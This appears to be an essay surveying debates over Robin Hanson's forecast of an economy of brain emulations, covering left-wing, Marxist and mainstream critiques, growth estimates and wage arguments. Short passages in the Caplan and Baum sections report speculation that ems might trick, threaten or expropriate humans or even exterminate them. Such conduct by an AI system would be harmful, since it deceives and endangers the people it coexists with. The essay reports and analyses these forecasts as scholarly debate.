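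The essay has a section called "Upload Politics", so Hughes was wrong to suggest that it ignored politics. In that section, Hanson urges societies to let uploads live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, because segregated groups are more likely to rebel. He also warns against treating uploads as property. Giulio Prisco, the journal's other commentator, thought the danger of slavery so great that uploads would need both laws and new security technology to protect them.

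But Hanson presents voters in the section mostly as a source of trouble. They lose their composure, fail to diversify their savings and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. He wanted someone to tell any "level heads" that almost everyone could be better off. He also argued against delaying uploads, forbidding copies and taxing uploads especially heavily. His reply that silence isn't opposition is fair for minimum wages and basic income, which he had not discussed, but it doesn't apply to the policies he argued against.

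The essay is also partly advocacy. In its final section, Hanson asks readers involved in politics to consider "sowing seeds of acceptance" of the transition and to help build institutions that would make it a gain for everyone. The comparison with *Capital* is about half right. Hanson did not present his forecast as destiny, since it depends on uploads arriving before other machine intelligence. But he thought that if they did, political resistance without a world government would only delay the outcome.

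### Whether the 2016 book answered Hughes

*The Age of Em* has sections on rights, redistribution, democracy and law, but Hanson treats politics mainly as one more thing to predict. In the section on rights, he says that many legal regimes could govern the creation of ems, but he sets aside the choice between them and continues to assume that most ems are made for paid work.

Hanson expects little redistribution. Governments today mostly try to reduce differences in average income between families within a nation, though *Em Redistribution* points out that in the United States these are only a third as large as the differences between siblings. The closest equivalent for ems would be differences in individual income between clans, which would be small because nearly everyone would earn close to subsistence. Clans would differ enormously in size, but governments today almost never take from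 families with many descendants to help families with few.

The post also reports that, over the past two centuries, large rises in top tax rates have mostly followed wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. In the United States the top rate rose from 15 to 67 per cent in 1917. Once Hanson allowed for such wars, rises did not correlate with democracy or with the ideology of the governing party. He draws only a weak conclusion about ems from this, but it counts against Hughes's reliance on democratic pressure. But top tax rates are weak evidence about public pensions or limits on working hours, which were closer to what Hughes had in mind.

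Hanson's *Introduction* calls em society less democratic than ours, and says that one vote per em would not work because ems run at such different speeds. Votes weighted by speed might work, but they would require intrusive monitoring and give the most say to those who could afford the most hardware. Competing cities might also commit to following betting markets that aim at profit or long-term influence. Hughes wanted voters to decide what kind of em economy there would be, but the book treats voting systems largely as a product of that economy.

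Hanson is open about this choice. In passages Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he is looking for what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He thinks it is hard to say which way to push the future without knowing where it would go if no one pushed. He also admits to breaking a taboo by assuming that social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people find lamentable. This is a better defence than he gave in 2006, because he states exactly what he has assumed.

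He also argues in the opening chapters that moderate controls may not be partial solutions. If governments set varying limits on reproduction, for example, they may select for those best at avoiding the limits. This is a serious objection to Hughes's hope of steering selection by law, but it concerns who wins in the end. A rule that gave ems free time for a few subjective centuries would still improve many lives, even if cheats eventually undermined it.

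The book's policy advice is closer to the 1994 essay than to anything Hughes proposed. Hanson recommends diversified portfolios and institutions that humans and ems share. His list of likely market failures includes ems that run too fast, cities that are not dense enough and excessive negotiation costs, but not low pay. In 2006 he had told Hughes that the usual step after building a baseline is to compare it with various regulations, counting the costs of monitoring, enforcement and evasion. The book discusses laws against copying only briefly, so most of that comparison remained to be done.

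## Marxist and anti-capitalist readings

Hughes wanted laws to make paid work bearable for ems. A Marxist would ask why minds that need no food, housing or body should have to sell their time to employers at all.

### The end of the body and the survival of the wage

Marxists usually call what they find wrong with futures like Hanson's "capitalist realism", a term they take from the British critic Mark Fisher. In *Capitalist Realism*, Fisher used it for the widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that nobody can even imagine a coherent alternative. He built on a saying, usually credited to Fredric Jameson or Slavoj Žižek, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. His main example was the film *Children of Men*, in which women have stopped having children and internment camps exist alongside franchise coffee bars. Fisher wrote that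 dystopias used to be a way of imagining how else people might live, but that this one mostly exaggerates the present.

A related complaint is that economists naturalize markets, presenting arrangements that depend on law and politics as if they were facts of nature. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to the cost of hardware only if courts enforce an em's loan, the law lets one person own the server that another person runs on, and police stop ems from using machines they haven't paid for. A society could decide any of these things differently, but Hanson's description can make the fall in wages sound like a natural process.

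The charge against Hanson is that he can imagine the end of the human body more easily than the end of wage labour. His ems have no biological bodies, can finish a career in five weeks and may share a name with millions of copies of themselves, but they still borrow money, pay rent and compete for jobs.

The closest published version of this charge targets radical transhumanists rather than Hanson. In *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021) observed that some of the most radical transhumanists assume capital will keep working through changes on a cosmic scale. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects technology to transform even death but still sees a need for "business models". They traced this outlook to the "extropianism" of the 1990s, the movement whose magazine published Hanson's first essay on uploads. They also noted that early twentieth-century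 socialists such as Alexander Bogdanov and J. D. Bernal had transhumanist ideas long before that, which shows that people can imagine remaking the body and abolishing wages together.

Hanson can fairly answer part of the charge by pointing out that he lists competitive markets among his assumptions and so doesn't present them as natural. He also says he chose the scenario partly because it is simple to analyse. A Marxist could answer that it is simple because economists have spent two centuries building tools for analysing markets and have built very few for anything else. *On Imagined and Science Fictional Futures*, an essay in a Marxist literary journal, makes a similar complaint about economic theory in general, calling its imagined futures variations on "the theme of capitalist inequality". Hanson's political sympathies may also have made the choice easier. He had told Hughes that he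 was not a libertarian, but when Horgan asked about his politics, he said that he leans libertarian "emotionally" and is not a fanatic.

The charge fits his account of the very long run better. There he treats poverty as the normal condition of living things and our affluence as the exception, which goes beyond choosing a convenient model.

### A small literature

Few writers on the left have discussed Hanson's scenario. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. It quotes Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future.

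Left-wing critics of longtermism have mostly addressed broader subjects than the em economy. The philosopher Alice Crary objects that longtermism draws attention away from the political causes of present suffering. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, warns that enormous numbers of possible future people can be used to excuse harm to actual ones. This warning is relevant to the utilitarian case for Hanson's world, in which a trillion ems can outweigh ten billion humans, but not to Hanson's argument about wages. Alexander Thomas's 2024 book *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* similarly covers transhumanism in general and its place in advanced capitalism.

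Critics who aren't Marxists can also dislike the role of work in Hanson's book. The host of a 2016 podcast interview with Hanson called the world it describes an "efficiency utopia" in which ems live to work. He complained that people can use economics to work out how to get something, but not what to want.

### Shares in the upload economy

In *Wetwares* (2003), the rhetoric scholar Richard Doyle quoted the investment advice in Hanson's 1994 essay and wrote that this advice leaves the anticipation of uploading "networked with the market". People who follow the advice begin to arrange their present lives around a future that may never come.

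Doyle doesn't dispute the economics, but his observation suggests how the forecast could help bring itself about, much as Fisher thought Margaret Thatcher's slogan "there is no alternative" had become self-fulfilling. People who move their savings into technology shares because they expect wages to collapse have a reason to oppose taxes on the owners of machines. The advice is still sensible for anyone who thinks the forecast might be right, since readers who ignored it would be left with nothing if wages did collapse.

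An anarchist essay against uploading quotes Hanson's description of tiny uploads that glow like Tinkerbell, but its class structure is very different from his. Its uploads are rich and keep their fortunes instead of leaving them to heirs, and a growing share of human workers have to take orders from them. The essay leaves out the effect of copying. In Hanson's argument, an upload who can be copied faces competition from its own copies, so most uploads should end up as poor workers.

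### Whether the owners would be safe

Hanson expects humans who own investments to do well, but Salvador Pueyo doubts that they would. Pueyo is an ecologist who supports degrowth, a movement for a smaller and more equal economy. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) cites Hanson's growth model and 2008 essay among works that promise tremendous profits to the owners of capital. He then asks what would happen if very advanced machines arrived in an economy whose governments served markets and avoided interfering with them. He is writing about artificial intelligence rather than ems, but his argument depends on competition between firms and would apply to both.

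Pueyo starts from what a firm has left to reinvest. In simplified form:

Retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes

Firms that retain more grow faster, so over time they make up more of the economy. Competition therefore works against anything that reduces what a firm retains. Wages fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines do the work more cheaply. Hanson says much the same. But payments to shareholders also slow a firm's growth, so Pueyo expects competition to eliminate them too, much as the clans that spent money on music and friendship lost ground to those that reinvested everything. He thinks the winners would be firms with no effective owners, or firms that own one another. In the end firms would buy only from other firms, and the economy would grow without serving anybody.

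However, shareholders don't need dividends. A woman who owns shares in a firm that pays none can sell a few to buy food without slowing the firm down. Her share of the economy shrinks as she spends, which Hanson accepts, but her wealth can still grow. Pueyo's conclusion therefore depends on firms no longer being owned by humans at all, and whether that could happen depends largely on company law.

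Pueyo also makes a simpler objection that is harder to answer. Bostrom argued that even a tiny fraction of an enormous economy would make every human rich. Pueyo replies that it wouldn't if the economy grew mostly in virtual goods while food stayed scarce. If a retired human's investments grow tenfold but the price of food rises twentyfold, she can buy only half as much food as before.

Like Bostrom, Pueyo wants to change what competition rewards. He suggests governments and customers could favour firms that score well on a "common good balance sheet", which would record how each firm treats workers and the environment. He also hopes the rich will support such changes once they realise machines could replace them too.

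### A worker or a piece of equipment

In a review of Hanson's book that Hanson quoted on his blog, Steve Fuller wrote that Hanson had shown him how markets reveal a kind of intelligence that people otherwise suppress. He also wrote that Hanson had confounded the usual debate by "effectively erasing the distinction between 'labour' and 'technology'". Hanson called this a fair description. Fuller isn't a Marxist, but his point about labour and technology matters a great deal to Marxists.

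Marx's account of profit depends on that distinction. In his theory, a worker sells her labour-power, or capacity to work, for a wage that buys what she needs to keep working. Suppose she works ten hours a day and produces enough in the first four to cover her wage. Her employer keeps what she produces in the other six, which Marx called surplus value and considered the source of profit. Machines and materials only pass their existing value on to the product. Marx called spending on them constant capital, and spending on wages variable capital.

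In Marx's scheme, whether an em is a worker or equipment would depend on who owns it. An em that owns itself and takes a job sells labour-power like any other worker, but one that a firm has bought, as it would buy a server, would be classed as equipment, as a slave is.

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) defends Marx's view that machines can't create value, but his argument implies that ems could. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box, whom the company replaces with a robot that drives identically and costs the same. Profits don't change, so the robot seems to create as much value as the driver did. Wright answers that Marx's theory is about why profits change. When customers start wanting restaurant meals delivered, human drivers notice and begin carrying food between fares, while the robots keep driving only passengers. Humans can improve any kind of work, he argues,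 whereas each machine can do only what its designers built it for. He concedes that a machine with the full range of human abilities could create value. A copy of the taxi driver's brain would have those abilities from the start, including the ability to notice the new demand for deliveries.

Another Marxist, Peter Ross (2023), thought Wright had misread Marx. In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. If creativity were the source of profit, relativity would have produced enormous profits. According to Ross, Marx would have counted only the patent office work, because Einstein did it for a wage.

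Ross then supposes that a robot, or a slave, works ten hours a day, spending four hours maintaining and reproducing itself and six making a widget. Since anyone can get more of these robots, competition drives the price of widgets to nothing. The owner gets plenty of widgets but no profit from selling them, so there is a surplus product without surplus value.

Applied to ems, the two accounts disagree only about the ones that somebody owns:

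| Worker | Hours worked | Hours that cover its upkeep | Surplus value by Wright's account | Surplus value by Ross's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired human | 10 | 4 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Ordinary robot | 10 | 4 | none | none |
| Em that a firm owns | 10 | 4 | 6 hours | none |
| Em that owns itself | 10 | 4 | 6 hours | 6 hours |

The two ems do the same work and run on the same hardware, so Ross's answer depends entirely on the law. This is awkward for him, because investors can finance new ems as freely as new robots. If competition between investors removes the profit from owning a robot, it should also remove the profit from hiring an em. Ross's explanation for human workers is that capitalists control the means of production, so workers have to accept their terms. That applies even more strongly to an em, which can't think unless somebody provides a computer.

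Ross also leaves out interest, which may take most of the surplus in Hanson's economy. The yearly cost of a computer in Hanson's growth model includes interest on its price. If interest makes up half of the $10,000 that each em lawyer pays for hardware and power, the 13.6 million lawyers pay $68 billion a year to whoever put up the money, even if their law firms make no profit. Marx counted interest as part of surplus value. A Marxist looking for exploitation in the em economy should therefore look first at the hardware bill, since competition leaves the employer with very little of the surplus.

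Atle Mikkola Kjøsen has made the fullest Marxist case that workers who aren't human could create value. In 2013 he asked whether androids could produce surplus value, and he returned to the question in *Inhuman Power* (2019), written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff. Marx defined labour-power as the mental and physical abilities of a human being, but *Inhuman Power* argues that AI casts doubt on restricting it to humans. The book instead emphasises a general capacity for work. A machine with this capacity could create value, it argues, if the machine also had to sell that capacity for a wage, and capital could then go on growing without any humans.

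In an interview with Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford explained that Marx used the term "dead labour" for the machines in the steam-driven factories he knew. These machines were the product of past work and needed living workers to set them in motion. Dyer-Witheford thinks AI could erase the border between living and dead labour. He expects human workers to lose their power gradually, over centuries, in a reversal of the process that drove peasants off the land and into factories.

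Hanson's humans lose their jobs much faster than that, but employers in his world still need human minds, which they copy. An em is living labour that runs on dead labour, the hardware, and whoever owns the hardware can switch it off. Lachlan Ross fears something like this in *Transhumanism as the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, and warns against leaving our bodies if that means digital capital completely absorbs living labour. Ross takes his examples from Kurzweil, who promises a life without pain or death, but the warning fits Hanson's economy better, because people who leave their bodies there certainly have to keep working.

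### Marx against Malthus

Hanson calls the low wages of the em world Malthusian, but Marx rejected the economist Thomas Malthus's view that population growth keeps workers poor. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx wrote that "every special historic mode of production has its own special laws of population". Blake likewise argued in *An American Looks at Karl Marx* that the surplus of workers under capitalism is not biological, though biological law may govern plants and animals.

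Marx argued that industry creates its own surplus of workers. Suppose a country's capital grows from £100 million to £400 million, while the share employers spend on wages falls from a half to an eighth. They spend £50 million on wages before and after, so the extra capital doesn't increase the demand for labour. Meanwhile, machines put people out of work. Marx called these people the industrial reserve army. They can fill new jobs when trade is good, and the threat of being replaced by them keeps wages down when trade is poor.

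Marx also thought that Malthus's mechanism was far too slow. Economists argued that high wages encourage workers to have more children, until there are too many workers and wages fall again. But Malthus himself admitted that new workers take 16 or 18 years to arrive, and in Marx's time a whole cycle of boom and slump took about ten. Marx's example was the English countryside in the 1850s, when labourers had been leaving for the army, the railways and the factories. In Wiltshire, weekly wages rose from seven shillings to eight. Farmers bought machinery instead of waiting for labourers to raise larger families, and soon there were too many labourers again.

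This second objection doesn't work against Hanson. If em lawyers demand $15,000 a year instead of $11,000, investors can start new copies as soon as they have the hardware, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Malthus argued that population growth pushes wages back down, and copying would make this happen faster than it ever did among humans.

Marx's first point holds up much better. Nothing in an em's nature makes it multiply. In the 1994 story, a copy of the lawyer is made because somebody lends the money and expects to be repaid from her wages. Marx wrote that the reserve army belongs to capital as completely "as if the latter had bred it at its own cost". He meant this as a comparison, but in Hanson's economy it is literally true. Saved copies, which cost almost nothing to store, are that economy's reserve army. They can't riot or join a union as unemployed humans could, though a copy's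 clan might refuse to let anyone run it.

Hanson and Marx also disagree about the share of employers' spending that will go to wages. Marx expected it to keep shrinking as employers bought more machinery. Hanson expects it to rise, but that depends on ems owning themselves. If firms own them, the wage share falls almost to nothing, as Marx would have predicted.

### Humans as the shareholders

In the Marxist reading, the ems are the working class, and the humans who live on investments belong to the class that lives off them. This is uncomfortable for the humans who might be expected to sympathise with the reading. Bryan Caplan, who is not a Marxist, made a similar comparison in Econlib (2016) when he objected to Hanson's talk of robots dominating the world. He meant to reassure readers by writing that robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers "dominate" shareholders.

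Hanson prefers to compare the humans to retirees, who live under the same laws and institutions as working people. But Fuller thought ems might find human needs as hard to understand as we find those of other primates, and suggested that humans would need a formal place in the ems' legal system, as some philosophers have proposed for animals. Hanson agreed this could happen after enough change, but he expected people to identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. Ems should therefore recognise humans as their own kind more readily than humans recognise ems.

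That may protect humans from neglect, but their interests would still conflict with those of the ems. If the em lawyers acted together to halve the interest they pay, each would keep another $2,500 a year, on top of the $1,000 she has left now, and the hardware's owners would lose $34 billion. Many of those owners would be retired humans with no other income. But Hanson would expect the lawyers' gain to disappear quickly, because lower hardware costs would make it profitable to start more copies.

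## What mainstream reviewers and economists disputed

Economists and newspaper reviewers mostly accepted the markets Hanson described but questioned what he expected to happen in them. The most persistent critic was Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist who works with Hanson at George Mason. Writing on Econlib in 2011, Caplan had summed up their shared view of wages as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer. But Caplan disliked *The Age of Em*, and in June 2016 he listed ten criticisms of it on Econlib. The two men argued about them on their blogs until late July.

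### Whether employers would copy the most docile people

Hanson predicts much of em life by analogy: ems are copies of humans, so they should also fall in love, make friends and resent bad bosses. Caplan objected that ordinary people are a poor guide to ems, who would be copied from a tiny sample picked by employers. He expected employers to pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He wrote on Econlib that, if so, at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong.

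Caplan later argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and he thought many would enslave the copies out of self-interest. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out what they were capable of, then punish any later copy that did worse. Owners would have little reason to fear a revolt because they would breed ems for docility, like farm animals.

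Hanson gave his fullest answer in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias. An overseer can see how hard a galley slave is rowing and whip him if he rows weakly. Threats work much less well if the boss sees only when the ship arrives, because many other things affect the length of a voyage. A captain who chooses a route around pirates knows things the owner doesn't, and can do damage in many hidden ways if he is resentful. Hanson thinks modern jobs are more like the captain's. Caplan's test would show how able an em is, but not whether it had ignored a problem that only it could have noticed.

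In his reply to Hanson, Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and soon produced a bomb. The example shows that frightened people can do complex work, but not that fear works better than pay. American scientists who were free to quit had built a bomb four years earlier.

An owner also gains little from slavery when wages are near subsistence. He could take the em lawyer's spare $1,000 a year, but if she then did a tenth less work, he would lose $1,100.

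Caplan's argument is harder to answer if ems are docile by temperament and nobody needs to frighten them. In *The Future of Slavery*, a quick review of the economic literature, Hanson reported that docility goes with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but even more with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He also said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots.

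However, this evidence is about typical docile people, and employers need only a few exceptional ones. Hanson uses the same reasoning when he argues that a single willing lawyer can bring down the pay of a whole profession. His estimates of how talent is spread give a rough idea of how much productivity employers would lose by hiring only docile workers. If docility is unrelated to ability and one person in ten is docile enough, the best docile worker would rank about tenth among ten billion people, and the best worker overall would be about 10 per cent more productive. If only one person in a thousand is docile enough, the gap would be about a third.

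An employer might accept a 10 per cent loss for a worker who never argues and rarely rests, but a loss of a third is a lot to accept. So selection would probably make ems more obedient than we are, but not the near-automata that Caplan describes. Hanson allows for this, noting that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

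Hanson's argument from the history of slavery is weaker. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10 per cent in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. In 1860, enslaved people were about a third of the South's population. Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so nobody would volunteer if they expected to wake up as a slave. But he conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector.

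Hanson was surprised that Caplan, a fellow economist and a libertarian, described competition almost as darkly as Scott Alexander had. Caplan argued in *Robin's Turing Test* that workers do well today partly because other people sympathise with them and partly because they can quit. He expected ems to have neither protection.

### An audit of five pages

Hanson didn't think docility mattered to most of the book, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from three of the book's six parts, and in *Hanson's Predictions* he judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations and found 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without those the figure fell to 31 per cent.

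The lower figure is slightly too favorable to Hanson, because he counted Caplan as agreeing that the em economy would grow "much faster" than ours. Caplan accepted that claim only because he took it to mean a few extra percentage points a year. The exercise still shows that Caplan's view of docility, if right, would undermine what Hanson says about clans, friendships and identity, but do little damage to what he says about wages or hardware.

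### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson settled on an estimate that the economy would double every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate.

Hanson bases part of his case on a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times longer. He concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

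The slow supply of workers keeps economies from growing that fast now. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that this limit would disappear once factories could make workers too. Economists call the simplest version an AK model:

Y = A × K

Output is proportional to capital, which here includes the workers. Growth therefore never slows down, and its speed depends on the share of output reinvested in making more capital. Factories that could double everything in three weeks by reinvesting all their output would take six weeks if they reinvested half.

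Hanson also looks at the pattern of past eras, which suggests the economy would double in a week to a month. The two methods roughly agree, but there have been very few jumps between eras, and the printer calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on.

Caplan thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy's growth, including zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to do. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that such obstacles delayed those earlier jumps in growth but didn't prevent them, and that a city that removed its obstacles might quickly come to dominate the world. Caplan answered that bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles, so an economy that doubled every month would have to overcome bottlenecks at an accelerating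 rate. He gave ems a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a century, and thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would then make the economy double every month. He also predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

Hanson's earlier growth model shows how much bottlenecks matter. With cautious numbers, its economy of intelligent machines doubles every 18 months. The model's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling all the workers, computers and other capital raises output by about 70 per cent. The shortfall from 1, which is 0.23, can represent things like land that factories can't make. For the same equation to produce monthly doubling, that shortfall would have to shrink to little more than 0.01, unless computers got cheaper much faster than the model assumes.

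Caplan has good reason to doubt that the economy could double in a month, but his own claim on Econlib, that it would never double even in a year, is no better supported. In a comment there, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan had named candidates, but he never estimated how much any of them would slow growth.

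Later writers on automation are also divided, though few of them discuss ems. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 per cent a year, plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but cautions against high confidence while questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks remain open. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) think that robot factories building more robot factories could eventually double the supply of physical labour in days. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* is sceptical, and calls just keeping a rich economy growing at 3 per cent a herculean task. Given this disagreement, odds of one in a million look far too confident, and a one-month doubling time is better treated as a fast case than as the central estimate.

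### A book with few humans in it

Caplan estimated that about 2 per cent of the book is about biological humans. He thought an author who was really neutral about whether ems are conscious would have given humans half the space. He also noted that Hanson calls ems our "descendants", though most people would use that word only for biological offspring, such as their great-grandchildren.

Hanson replied that a book applying social science to ems would be unreadable if it couldn't call them people. He added that very little happens to humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan found it bizarre to say that little happens to humans, since by Hanson's own account they become rich and idle almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to politics and religion.

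Caplan has the stronger argument here, because losing nearly every human job within a year or two can hardly count as very little.

Caplan also doubted that humans would be safe. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a calendar year would be about 40 per cent. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year, or one every ten years as a typical em experiences time. With 25-year generations, the chance is about 18 per cent. Hanson said he had offered only a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After the two men debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent, which is still a high risk given that his book describes humans as comfortable retirees.

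In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) also thought Hanson too optimistic, because he expected ems to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson answered in *Baum on Age of Em* that clever people have always lived alongside less clever ones without taking everything they own. That is true among humans, but no group of humans has ever thought a thousand times faster than its neighbours, as Hanson expects ems to do.

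Caplan wasn't troubled by his own forecast, because he expected ems to be docile and doubted they would feel anything. He hoped the age of em would come, since docile ems would leave humans rich and safe, but he thought it astronomically unlikely.

### In the newspapers

The newspaper reviewers mostly enjoyed the book but disliked the world it describes. In the *Guardian*, Steven Poole called that world a "hellish cyberworld" but admired Hanson's "brilliantly weird extrapolations". In a *Wall Street Journal* review that Hanson quoted in *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin thought it looked grim but still hoped ems would come soon. He doubted only the timing, writing that if engineers were close to emulating human brains, they should already have emulated an ant's.

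In her *Financial Times* review, which Hanson discussed in *FT Reviews Age of Em*, Sarah O'Connor said that he was briefest and most tentative on some of the most profound questions, such as rights and morality. She thought this reasonable in a book that sticks to what is predictable, but felt it left "a hole" for science fiction writers to fill. She also wondered whether today's economic and social theories would still hold, and found some forecasts old-fashioned, such as male ems preferring youthful good looks and female ems preferring wealth. Hanson replied that researchers have found such preferences in many cultures.

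Tyler Cowen, another colleague of Hanson's, called the book wonderful but said in Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016) that the future it describes won't happen. The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future, and he saw no sign of it in market prices, including those of 100-year bonds. Hanson replied in *Tyler Says Never Ems* that Levitin is a neuroscientist, and that casual talk with a phone expert in 1960 wouldn't have revealed that mobile phones were coming either. Bond prices are also weak evidence, because at 4 per cent interest, a 100-year bond's payments after its eightieth year make up only about 4 per cent of its price. Investors could therefore expect ems late in the century and still pay almost the same price.

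### What social science can predict

Baum welcomed Hanson's use of social science, because most people who write about uploading were trained in physical science, computing or philosophy. But he found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson supported his claim that ems would gather in cities by citing a press article about Amazon's large data centres. Hanson made a better argument in his reply. He said that economists understand fairly well why cities grow and what limits them, and that ems who meet in virtual reality cause little traffic, which removes a major limit on city growth without losing most of the advantages.

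Baum also thought that Hanson had let his own hopes shape his picture of the em world, especially in the pages on prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. Hanson answered that futurists expect better machines but rarely expect better institutions, and that a more competitive world would probably adopt both. That is a reason to expect new institutions in general, but not the particular ones he favours.

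Baum concluded that different authors "would often reach different conclusions about the same topic". Standard theories describe tendencies, so an author has to decide which theory applies and which tendency is strongest. Caplan's audit supports this, since he and Hanson work together and agree about wages but disagreed on 12 of 19 claims, even by Hanson's count.

The political scientist Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* was grateful for the book but noted that its longest discussion of war takes up two and a half pages. He expected more wars because ems care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which rivals can't easily divide. Those wars might create strong central authorities, in which case Hanson would need a theory of the state.

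These critics mostly dispute Hanson's inferences or dislike the result, whereas Hughes and the Marxists ask why ems should live by the market at all. Baum identifies market organisation as a central premise but doesn't pursue the point. The political scientist Henry Farrell comes closer to questioning it in Washington Monthly. He doubts that competition quickly finds the most efficient arrangements, since firms also copy one another and respond to politics. He also thinks Hanson has an economist's priorities, putting markets first and expecting hierarchy either to serve them or to disappear. Farrell takes his alternative from Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which whoever can copy a mind can also reshape or break it, and copied minds fill vast hierarchies of exploitation.

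## Is the poverty caused by markets or by free copying, and could law prevent it?

Hanson's left-wing critics mostly blame the market for the poverty of his ems, but Hanson thinks such poverty is much older than capitalism. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson tells readers who find near-subsistence wages scary that almost every animal has lived on the equivalent, as did almost every human until a few hundred years ago. Those humans included foragers, slaves, serfs and free peasants, who lived under very different rules about property. If Hanson is right, abolishing capitalism would not by itself make ems richer, but limiting the number of copies might.

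### Selection and the dreamtime

Hanson's explanation is evolutionary. If some people want more children than others, and children tend to want families as large as their parents wanted, then people who want large families make up a growing share of each generation. In 1994 Hanson cited the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in 100,000 belonged to such a group, all other couples had two children, and all the group's children stayed and had families as large as their parents did, the group would outnumber everyone else within eight generations.

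Economic growth can outrun this process for a while, but Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, that it can't forever. If income doubled just once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Once growth slows, any group that multiplies even slightly faster than the economy will pull income per head down to near subsistence, "unless strong central controls prevent it".

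Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because wealth protects people from the consequences of beliefs and values that don't help them survive or multiply. His examples include small families and vast spending on medicine that doesn't make people healthier. He expected our distant descendants to be poor but basically happy. Almost fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, also on Overcoming Bias, he admitted he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

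Among ordinary humans, this kind of selection is slow and unreliable, because children take a generation to grow up and often reject their parents' values. An em's copy starts with the same values as its original and is ready to work at once. If one em in a million belonged to a clan that doubled every month, and the other clans stayed the same size, that clan would be as large as all the others combined after 20 months. Hanson expects the em era to last about that long.

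Hanson wrote in 1994 that selection would favour uploads who got the best long-term return on everything they spent, including on leisure. Selection therefore doesn't favour poverty as such. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become less common, but so would those who copied themselves just because they liked company, since their copies wouldn't earn enough to pay for more. Investors would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values.

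This argument requires freedom to reproduce, but not wages or private property. A commune that shared everything equally would also grow until the shares were barely enough to live on, if any member could make copies who were entitled to a full share. A reader of the dreamtime essay objected that it isn't reasonable to assume this freedom, because people in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. Hanson's "unless" already allows for that. He also wrote that choices made during the dreamtime might permanently change the options open to our descendants, which leaves more room for politics than his evolutionary argument suggests.

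### Changing one assumption at a time

The invented example of the em lawyers can help separate the effects of copying from those of ownership. Clients spend $150 billion a year on legal work, and each lawyer's hardware and power cost $10,000. In the baseline, copying is free, each lawyer owns herself and the clans compete. Each other row changes one of these conditions.

| Change | Em lawyers | Price of a year's work | Left after hardware | Who receives it |
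|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 million | $11,000 | $1,000 | The em |
| The law caps copies at 5 million | 5 million | $30,000 | $20,000 | Whoever holds the permit to run a copy |
| Private firms own the ems | 13.6 million | $11,000 | $1,000 | The firms |
| The public owns the ems | 13.6 million | $11,000 | $1,000 | The treasury |
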